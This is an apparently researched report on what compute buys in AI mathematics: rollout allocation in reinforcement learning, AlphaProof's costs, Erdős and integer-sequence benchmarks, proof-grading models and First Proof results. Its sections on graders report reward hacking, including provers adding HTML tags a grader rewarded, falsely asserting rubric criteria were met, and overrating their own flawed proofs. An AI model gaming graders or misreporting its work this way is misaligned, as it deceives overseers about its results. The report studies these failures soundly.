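DUET also takes length into account. It sets the number of rollouts in proportion to

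$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where *σ* measures how much the problem's recent rollouts differed in their effect on the model, and *L* is their average length. If two problems have the same *σ* but one needs rollouts four times as long, it gets half as many.

SARA, Nomand and colleagues' method, decides partway through a group whether to continue it. Once a group has one pass and one failure, it is mixed and therefore certain to be useful. If the first *n* rollouts in a group of 8 have all failed, the chance that the full group will be mixed is (8 − *n*)/9, assuming every value of *p* was equally likely beforehand. After six failures this is 22%. When the chance falls below a threshold, SARA drops the problem and uses the remaining rollouts on a new one.

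| Method | Compared with | Measured saving | Accuracy, method and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based allocation | Standard GRPO | None (about 5% slower) | 58.6%, 56.8% |
| DUET, same number of rollouts | Standard GRPO | 1.62 times as fast | 61.6%, 56.8% |
| DUET, half as many rollouts | Standard GRPO | 2.51 times as fast | 62.1%, 56.8% |
| SARA | Dynamic sampling | 22% fewer rollouts | 53.3%, 54.0% |
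| SARA with difficulty prediction | Dynamic sampling | 67% fewer rollouts | 54.9%, 54.0% |

Hu and colleagues measured the results in the first three rows, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a benchmark of 500 contest problems. The last two rows are averages over five benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they aren't comparable with the first three.

Some of these savings are less certain than they look. Hu and colleagues list DUET at half budget as 2.51 times as fast in their main results but 1.73 times as fast in a test of its components, with identical accuracy in both. SARA's saving is large partly because dynamic sampling uses so many rollouts, since it generates full groups and discards those without mixed results. Difficulty prediction on its own reached 53.1% with about 150,000 rollouts, while SARA used about 490,000 to reach 53.3%. Most of the benefit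 in the last row may therefore come from the prediction.

### Do these methods bring harder problems within reach?

These rules move attempts away from the hardest problems. If *p* is close to zero, variance-based allocation gives a problem few rollouts, and SARA drops it after a short run of failures. This makes sense for improving the model's average performance, because most of those attempts would have taught it nothing. But a person who wants to solve one particular open problem has to keep running attempts that these rules would cancel.

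"Hard" problems can also be ones that the model solves only occasionally, and DUET does shift attempts towards these when rollouts are scarce. The problems in its training set have an average difficulty of 3.51. Weighted by the rollouts each problem received, the average was 3.45 at full budget, so DUET slightly favoured easier problems, but it was 3.56 at half budget and 3.71 at a quarter. At a quarter of the budget, the weighted average kept rising during training and reached 3.87 in the last pass through the data.

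Learning faster from moderately hard problems may also indirectly help a model succeed on harder ones. This requires problems of intermediate difficulty, which were missing for Andrews–Curtis. A developer could also use the speedup to make more attempts at hard problems, but training 2.5 times as fast allows only 2.5 times as many attempts. This would make little difference to a problem with a success probability of one in a billion.

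The accuracy figures can't settle the question because they measure how often a model succeeds on ordinary benchmarks. A better test would give models trained with and without these methods many attempts at problems the starting model had never solved, and compare their pass@*k* at a large *k*.

Hubert and colleagues describe a scheduler in AlphaProof's general training that prioritized new problems and those with mixed results. It lowered the priority of any problem that remained unsolved after a set number of attempts, but each recent failure also increased the search budget for the next attempt, up to a limit. Hard problems therefore got fewer but longer attempts. This seems better for problems that may only need more search, though it wastes more computing power on problems beyond the system's ability.

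### Paying for one target: AlphaProof

AlphaProof had two kinds of training, one shared by all problems and one aimed at particular targets. The shared part began with about 10 TPU days of training on human-written Lean proofs. Translating problems into Lean to make them checkable then took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the roughly 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning. At a hypothetical price of $1 per TPU hour, the shared training would have cost about $4.3 million.

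When the trained system still couldn't prove a target problem, Hubert and colleagues built a curriculum of variants around it. They asked a language model for variants, giving it examples from a collection of 791 pairs of problems and variants. The results included simpler or more general versions of the target, possible lemmas, analogous problems and steps of a proof. A separate program made small systematic changes to the target's assumptions and conclusion. The most promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembled the target, became starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. This produced hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for each target.

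A copy of the trained model then tried to prove or disprove the variants and the target. Failed attempts didn't change the model, but each proof or disproof became training data. Training stopped once the model proved the target.

At the same imaginary price, the longest version, at 500 TPU days per problem, would cost $12,000 per target. That figure averages over successes and failures, so it understates the price of a success. The solve rates given earlier show how much computing power each additional solution took:

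| Change in method | TPU days per extra Olympiad problem solved | TPU days per extra Putnam problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 minutes of search to 12 hours | 5 | 4 |
| From 12 hours of search to 50 TPU days of training on variants | 490 | 810 |
| From 50 to 500 TPU days of training on variants | 10,000 | 4,200 |

The first row is the extra half a TPU day per problem divided by the rise in the solve rate, and the other rows are calculated the same way. With each increase in budget, an additional solution took far more compute, as expected if the methods that used less compute had already solved the easier problems. Training on variants let AlphaProof solve more problems, but it took so much compute that its developers could use it only for problems they particularly wanted to solve.

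Quick checks also saved some of this computation at the 2024 Olympiad. Four of the five non-geometry problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. A language model produced 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong answers on two of the problems, which left few candidates for the compute-intensive attempts. On a third it eliminated only 7%.

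*NanoProof* (2026), which describes a much smaller prover, estimates AlphaProof's total computing at 302,010 TPU days, assuming the longest training for each of 244 test problems. About two-fifths of that would be used for training on individual target problems. The total is roughly 63,000 times NanoProof's own computing budget, but that budget excludes the computing used to produce the existing set of formal problems NanoProof relied on. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

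AlphaProof Nexus has since superseded AlphaProof as Google DeepMind's system for open problems. In the full version, a general language model plans the proof and calls AlphaProof to fill gaps. In one example from Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof spent about 10 minutes on the first set of gaps and less than 3 on the second. The basic agent, which matched the full system on the nine Erdős problems, doesn't use AlphaProof at all. Tsoukalas and colleagues see this as part of a shift from specially trained provers to simple loops in which a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it. Training Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic agent's language model, also cost money, but Google can spread that cost over the model's other uses, while the cost of training AlphaProof had to be justified by its proofs alone.

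## What fixed budgets have bought on open problems

When an AI company announces that its model has solved an open problem, it seldom discloses how many other problems the model failed to solve or what all the attempts cost. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes four weaknesses in much of the public evidence:

- People announce successes but not failures.
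- They often leave out the number of attempts and the computing power used.
- They often leave out how much human guidance the model had.
- They often leave out how far the problem overlaps with earlier literature.

For three evaluations from 2026, researchers published the number of open problems attempted and at least some of the costs. The prices below cover search by trained models at the developers' standard rates and exclude the cost of training.

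### One attempt at each of 68 conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models worked without human help or internet access but had Lean, computer algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, resolved none.

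The first of the two, problem 74, is about colouring graphs. A graph is a network of points joined by edges, and a colouring must give the two ends of every edge different colours. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if any *n* of its points could be coloured with two after deleting very few edges. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the number of deleted edges grows slowly enough with *n*, three colours are always enough for the whole graph. The proof took 15 hours and cost $218.

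Problem 126 concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of *n* positive integers. Erdős and Turán proved that this number is at least a constant times log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*. GPT-6 Astra found such a proof in 16 hours for $247.

The other 66 attempts failed. At $300 each, the whole run cost about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per resolution, but two successes are too few for a precise estimate. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 0.4% to 10%, which puts the cost per resolution between $3,000 and $80,000.

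The software also enforced the $300 limit using the wrong prices. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software metered spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and the failed attempts cost between $545 and $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only resolutions under $300, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The $20,300 figure is therefore what the run would have cost if every failed attempt had stopped at $300. The actual run cost about $37,000 and resolved three conjectures, or about $12,000 each.

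The mistake may have changed how GPT-6 Astra paced its work, which the correction can't undo. When the model had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 remaining.

### Repeated attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom also made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and several agent setups. In total, the model resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
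|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Whether graphs with enough edges contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the largest graphs without a given pattern can grow | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

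They completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and none succeeded.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. The 14 successful attempts cost only $4,566, about 2% of the total, so a reliable way to tell in advance which problems were tractable would have been worth far more than a cheaper model.

The first $20,000 or so bought two resolutions, and the next $200,000 bought three more. Adamczewski and Bloom correctly conclude that spending more finds more, but the later resolutions cost an average of about $67,000, between six and seven times as much as each of the first two. This is only a rough measure of the returns to spending, because the later attempts varied in budget and setup, and some went to problems that GPT-6 Astra had already solved. Those repeats cost little, though, and most of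 the extra money went on conjectures that the model never resolved.

The pattern resembles the two humps in the Andrews–Curtis experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts on problems 74 and 126 and in none of the 172 attempts on 56 others. Only three problems had mixed results. If those 172 attempts were independent, their average success probability is unlikely to be above about 2%. A few of the 56 could still be solvable with more attempts, because 2% is an average and a problem with a success probability of 0.5 would go unsolved in three attempts one time in eight.

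Compared with the scores, the repeats are also better evidence that GPT-6 Astra is stronger than the other four models. The difference between scores of two and zero out of 68 could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, while the other models all failed on both.

Another attempt at a solved problem can produce a new argument and a stronger result. The four proofs for problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, which show that the number of primes is at least a constant times $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ or $n^{1/2}$. All three bounds grow faster than log *n*, so the proofs pass the same check, but the last bound is much stronger. Stopping at the first accepted proof might have yielded only the weakest bound.

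Epoch AI counted 17 conjectures solved by late October. Many of the later solutions came from the October release described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, in which an internal model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Those results were produced outside the benchmark's fixed budget, so the count doesn't show that $300 now buys more.

### What "a few hundred dollars per problem" means

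Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problem statements in the Formal Conjectures library as of early February 2026. It resolved nine of them, or 2.5%, at a cost of "a few hundred dollars per problem". That figure could apply to each of the 353 problems attempted or to each of the nine solved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues compare costs "per successfully proven problem". They acknowledge that these figures don't include the full cost of discovery, because finding which of the 353 problems were tractable took a lot of computing power.

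The cost of the failed searches is undisclosed. Each search was limited to 3,000 episodes, not to a dollar amount. In an episode, the model edits a proof over many turns while Lean checks its changes. If every search had cost $300, the nine results would have cost about $11,800 each. The true figure is probably higher, because failed searches used all their episodes and successful ones stopped early.

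Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine results belong to seven problems, of which only four are unambiguously resolved. Two of the results answer the first two parts of problem 12. The answer to the second part implies the answer to the first, and the third part remains open. For problem 138, the system proved only a variant.

### Why the simpler agent cost more on the hardest problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two agents' costs on the nine problems both had solved. They ran 100 independent basic subagents on each problem, then grouped the results to estimate how teams of up to ten would have done. The full system made ten attempts per problem, each with ten subagents working together. A team's cost included the cost of every member up to the first success.

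The full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on four others.

A likely reason is that members of a basic team share nothing. Each one can build on its own earlier episodes, but if a proof depends on one difficult lemma, every member has to find it alone. In the full system, a subagent can continue from the best draft any of them has produced. AlphaProof's results also go into a shared store, so no subagent has to redo a gap that AlphaProof has already filled. Sharing saves a lot of work when progress is rare. On an easier problem, one subagent will probably finish soon without help, and the extra subagents and graders mostly add cost.

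Part of the saving on problem 125 may come from AlphaProof alone, because the basic agent also became more efficient there when it could call AlphaProof. The costs exclude AlphaProof's computing, about $60 per problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that including it didn't change the outcome.

These results don't show which agent explores a large set of open problems more cheaply. The comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, and the basic agent never ran on the other 344 statements. The comparison also averages costs only over teams that succeeded, while on a new set most of the money would go on failures.

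The basic agent solved none of the nine problems when it used the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with 100 subagents per problem and 24 hours. AlphaProof searching on its own also solved none, with about 64 TPU hours per problem.

### Easier conjectures and smaller budgets

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the full system on 492 conjectures about integer sequences and proved 44 of them, or 9%. *OEIS Open*, the benchmark built from those conjectures, reports results for ordinary language models on the same set, with one attempt each and a limit of $50. The models had only a command line with Lean and mathematical software, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%.

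These agents were much simpler than AlphaProof Nexus, but they used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were two to three months newer than the model inside it. So the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of simplicity from that of a better model. More elaborate agents and access to research papers didn't change the results on a random subset of 100 conjectures.

Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. In 2015 Sun conjectured that a certain way of writing whole numbers as sums is unique only for 1, 4 and 6. A Claude model disproved this, at a cost of $41, by proving that it is also unique for 51,156.

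Some of the 147 results may be for statements that don't match the intended problems. Human reviewers checked the statements behind AlphaProof Nexus's 44 proofs, but *OEIS Open* used the whole set of statements without further review.

The average successful attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost $10. The other 345 attempts would have cost up to $50 each, or $17,250 in total, which raises the cost per resolution to about $127. The same calculation for the other runs gives:

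| Run | Resolved | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per resolution, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 2 of 68 | $233 | About $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 5 of 68 | $326 | About $44,000 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 9 of 353 | A few hundred dollars | Not disclosed |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 44 of 492 | About $10 | Not disclosed |
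| Claude Opus 4.8, integer sequences | 147 of 492 | $10 | About $127 |

For the integer sequences, leaving out the cost of failures makes a resolution look about 13 times cheaper than it was. For FrontierMath Erdős, it looks over 40 times cheaper. The error grows as success becomes rarer, so it is largest on the hardest problems.

*OEIS Open* also gives the clearest picture of what more spending buys. The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points, or about 49 conjectures, for each tenfold increase in spending. Raising the limit from $5 to $50 would therefore add about 49 resolutions for roughly $16,000, or $330 each. If the trend continued, raising it from $50 to $500 would add another 49 for roughly $140,000, or $2,900 each. The trend showed no clear plateau up to $200, the highest limit tested. At that limit, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44% of the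 subset of 100.

Cost also depends on the kind of proof required. Tao cites First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems that their contributors have solved but whose solutions were never posted online. In the second batch of ten problems, at least one of four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven, and computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The systems could write in ordinary mathematical language and didn't have to formalize their proofs, but expert referees had to judge them, and the computing cost doesn't include the referees' time.

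### Which of Tao's complaints the runs meet

The complaint about unreported failures doesn't apply to these three evaluations, since each used a fixed list of problems and reported how many the systems resolved. But the success rates depend on who chose the problems. Bloom looked for difficult and important ones, while Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini pick 500 sequence conjectures from 2,649, avoiding famous problems and favouring ones that seemed suited to automated proof. A 30% success rate on that selection is weak evidence about open problems in general.

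The two Epoch AI benchmarks give much better information about costs than AlphaProof Nexus does. Both fix a budget for every attempt, so a reader can work out a price that includes failures. Epoch AI also publishes the code for running FrontierMath Erdős, so outsiders can test a new model under the same conditions. This helps address the lack of comparisons between models on the same problems, a fifth weakness that Adamczewski and Bloom add to Tao's list.

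The systems also received little human guidance. The models in both benchmarks worked alone in published setups. AlphaProof Nexus worked alone on its lists too, although people clarified the wording of problems 125 and 741(i) partway through. These clarifications changed the questions but gave the system no ideas for the proofs.

The hardest objection to answer is that a proof overlaps with the existing literature. A model can't copy a complete solution to a problem that is still open, but it can combine known techniques or make a small change to an old argument. Adamczewski and Bloom expect mathematicians to need time to work out how GPT-6 Astra's proof for problem 571 relates to the substantial earlier work on that problem. The relation is already clearer for problem 12. After Tsoukalas and colleagues shared AlphaProof Nexus's proofs, it emerged that a minor adjustment to a construction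 in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both parts. Nobody had noticed this in 56 years, although several mathematicians had published partial results.

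## Problems with no automatic check

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and no program can decide whether such a proof is correct. Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. If models could improve only where a program computes the reward, problems that need long written proofs should be among the last that AI solves.

When written proofs can't be checked automatically, developers can train a language model to grade them and use its grades as the reward. Alternatively, a model may learn to reason on problems with checkable answers and apply the same skill to written proofs, without a separate reward for proofs.

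### Training a model to grade proofs

A *model grader* is a language model that scores attempts when no program can check whether they are correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built one for contest mathematics. The team collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Experts scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

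The grader reads a proof, lists the errors it finds and gives a score. If an expert gave the proof a score of $s$ and the grader gives it $s'$, the grader's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, as long as it follows the required format. A program can compute this reward by using the experts' scores as an answer key, even though it can't judge the proof itself.

A grader trained this way could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors on the grader's list exist and justify the score. Experts again supplied the training data, this time by rating the grader's analyses. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced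 those ratings itself, so they are weak evidence that the analyses improved.

### Rewarding a prover for judging its own work

The prover writes a proof and then a review of that proof, ending in a score. Shao and colleagues added the review because their prover tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors in them. For a response in the right format, the prover's reward is

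$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the review. With $m = 1$, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the grader scores a failed proof correctly, the prover gets a higher reward for reporting the error than for claiming success, and a higher one still for fixing it. But the reward formula uses the grader's score, which may be wrong. If the grader misses a fatal error, a prover that reports the error gets 0.76 and one that rates the proof perfect gets 1. So the reward favours reporting only errors that the grader can find.

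As the prover improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the grader needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring of these examples too. The grader analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported errors are real. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or 1 if no analysis finds a real error. This procedure replaced all human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

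For the hardest contests, the finished model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts judged the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. A manufactured reward can clearly work for contest proofs, but the search takes a lot of compute, because a large model must reason through 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision.

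### How often graders are wrong

Graders do worse on research mathematics than on contest proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on both. In eight readings, the model found around 90% of the faulty steps in the contest proofs, but roughly 60% of the known errors in 100 research papers that their authors had later corrected.

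A third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, found 54% of them in one reading. It found 66% when it first rewrote each proof as self-contained steps with explicit premises, then checked the steps one at a time. With either method, about a quarter of its objections matched none of the errors the referees had identified.

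Further readings hardly helped the plain method. One model's readings tend to miss the same errors, so passing all 64 is much weaker evidence than passing 64 independent readings would be. If each reading had an independent 30% chance of catching an error, 64 readings would almost never miss it. Similarly, *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a model accepted wrong proofs more often when it had also written them, even in separate calls.

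Experts also disagree about how to mark proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to produce 48 test cases, each marked out of 7. Two experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

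For training, the most important figure is how many wrong proofs a grader accepts. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from research papers. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model grader had accepted and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs.

This share depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If the prover succeeds with probability $p$, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

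$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $f$ = 5%, this gives:

| Success probability | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 17% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the grader rewards about 500 wrong proofs for every correct one. Group-relative training would have plenty of mixed groups, but almost all of them would reinforce wrong proofs that the grader accepts. A model grader is therefore useful mainly when *p* is not far below *f*. Lean's false acceptance rate is so close to zero that a single accepted proof is meaningful evidence of a correct one even when *p* is one in a million.

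### How provers exploit graders

The value of *f* can also rise during training, because a prover that happens to produce something the grader wrongly accepts will produce it more often. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this on school arithmetic problems with known answers. A small language model did the grading during training. The scores it gave rose sharply, but the trained model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The trained model had learned to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags, which the grader rewarded. Penalizing drift from an earlier copy of the model largely prevented this.

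Other exploits resemble bluffing. Developers often give the grader a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each earn marks. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained with such a grader increasingly asserted that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing, and the grader could still award high scores. To measure how much these claims had inflated the scores, the researchers had a model regrade the responses that contained them. This second grader had to ignore bare claims and quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met, and the scores fell.

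*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured grader exploitation outside mathematics by having a stronger model from another family score the same responses as the training grader. On a set of research questions, the training grader's scores kept rising while the stronger model's scores fell 22 points from their peak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that better graders reduce this exploitation but don't eliminate it.

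Exploitation isn't inevitable. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, and a smaller model used the schemes to grade the attempts. An experienced evaluator then read a sample of the finished model's proofs, found no clear sign of exploitation, and agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's marks on most problems. The sample was small, and Gemini 3 Pro was not the grader used in training. Still, a model that had learned mainly to exploit its grader should have produced visibly bad proofs.

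The marking schemes probably helped, because they list the steps that a proof must contain. But writing one requires a good idea of how a solution goes, so marking schemes can help train general skill on solved problems but can't provide a reliable reward for an open problem.

### From checkable answers to written proofs

The second route depends on *carry-over*, where skill learned on checkable answers also improves written proofs. Carry-over can be poor in small models. Qu and colleagues' starting model scored 55.8% on Olympiad questions with a final answer but only 20.4% on Olympiad proofs. Its proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which the evaluator blamed on too much training for final answers. Two larger models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, both scored 70.5% on the questions with answers but differed on the proofs, scoring 34.1% and 43.1% respectively.

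Skill carried over better from proofs to final answers than from final answers to proofs. Reinforcement learning on proofs raised the small model's final-answer score from 57.5% to 67.5%, although its training included no answer-only questions.

### First Proof

The best test of written proofs on research problems is First Proof, which mathematicians run using unpublished results from their own research. A model therefore can't look up the solution, but experts know a solution exists. The project tests only what *First Proof* (2026) calls the final and most well-specified stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the framework.

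The first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, was open to anyone and had no formal grading. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, estimated that six to eight were solved. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Only one of the submitted solutions came with a check in Lean, according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

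In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made the test much stricter. They ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, and several leading models had failed to solve it in a 30-minute trial. Two or three expert referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the 10 problems had at least one passing solution.

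The successes varied in originality. Richard Schwartz contributed the second problem, a variant of a theorem he had already published about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by adapting his argument, sometimes line by line and without proper credit. The system ProofCouncil found a new argument for the fifth problem, about a randomly perturbed heat equation, and proved a stronger intermediate result than the one in the human solution.

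The failures show why such proofs are hard to grade. Referees often found that a proof worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest one. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. The paper it cited is real but contains no such theorem. A grader that rewards detail and confident citation would tend to accept both kinds of proof.

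In October 2026, five systems attempted a third batch of ten new problems, which had human proofs of up to 12 pages. For the first time, a wrong solution could earn a negative score, so leaving a problem blank could score higher than submitting a wrong solution.

| System | Batch | Problems solved | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query per problem | Second | 4 of 9 | $117 |
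| ProofCouncil | Second | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested directly | Third | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | Third | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| Humanize, using the open-weight Kimi K3 | Third | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

The counts for the second batch come from *ProofCouncil* (2026), which analysed nine of the problems for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Those for the third come from a press release by First Proof (2026). First Proof reports that each system gained two problems, which implies one more success for each system in the second batch than these counts show. The problems and the scoring also changed between batches, so the improvement is only approximate. But some system solved every problem in the third batch, so AI systems can solve research problems that have no automatic check.

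It is less clear whether this success came from carry-over. Castelvecchi reports that many of AI's successes in mathematics came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Johnson the same about the model that solved the unit distance problem. But general training can include many mathematical problems, with rewards from programs, model graders or both. First Proof tested only finished systems, so its results can't show which of the two routes produced the success.

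The failure of the open-weight system suggests that carry-over from checkable questions to proofs varies between models. First Proof cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models were roughly four months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks. But on these proofs, reviewers placed Kimi K3 below the leading model of ten months earlier. That is one model in one setup, but Qu and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on checkable questions wrote proofs of different quality.

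### Does training add ability?

Carry-over would also be limited if reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For example, a model might have a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems before training, and afterwards a 90% chance on each of eight and no chance on the other two. At pass@1, the trained model would score 72% and the original 2%. At pass@256, the trained model would score 80% and the original 99%.

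In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the original models caught up as *k* grew and often overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

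One reply was that a model can reach a correct final answer by luck if it has enough attempts. Later in 2025, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its original version on recent American Invitational Mathematics Examinations at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, a language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on a grader with the weaknesses described above.

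Another reply was that the training runs had been too short. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original model failed on every attempt. But on several mathematics benchmarks where the original was already fairly strong, pass@128 stayed flat or fell while pass@1 rose.

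The 2026 evidence is also mixed. The programming results in *Don't Let Gains FADE* show no reversal, but they also show little sign of new ability, because pass@1 rose far more than pass@100. Qu and colleagues' results suggest that new skill can also come from imitation. Imitating proofs by a much larger model raised their small model's score on one proof benchmark from 20.4% to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 40.0%. On a second benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the score more, from 33.3% to 44.9%. These are average scores, so they don't show what either model could do in many attempts.

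AlphaProof is stronger evidence that training can add ability, since its earlier versions could not match the final one even with far more search. It trained on millions of formal statements, for much longer than the models in the pass@*k* comparisons. It seems likely that short training mostly makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often, while long training on varied problems can extend the range of problems it can solve.

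The distinction between gaining a new ability and making an existing solution more likely matters less when the budget is fixed. A model that fails a problem in 1,024 attempts may still have a one-in-a-million chance of solving it on each attempt. If each rollout costs 50 cents and checking is free, raising that chance to one in a hundred cuts the expected cost of a success from $500,000 to $50, which in practice is as good as a new ability.

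Training reliably improves pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and this is even more valuable when no program can check the result. If a program can check the answer, one success in a thousand attempts is enough, because the program will find it. For a written proof, someone has to pick the correct attempt out of the thousand, so pass@1 is the more useful measure.

### What each route implies for the order of solution

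If training on problems with automatic checks also enables AI to solve many problems without them, then whether a problem has a check is a poor predictor of when AI will solve it. First Proof supports this for research problems with fairly short proofs. Similarity to published results seems to have mattered more there, since Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best on problems structurally similar to results in the literature. If the training carries over only weakly, developers need to reward written proofs separately, and AI should solve problems with automatic checks before others. Model graders narrow that gap on problems that a prover already solves fairly often, but they help least on the hardest ones.

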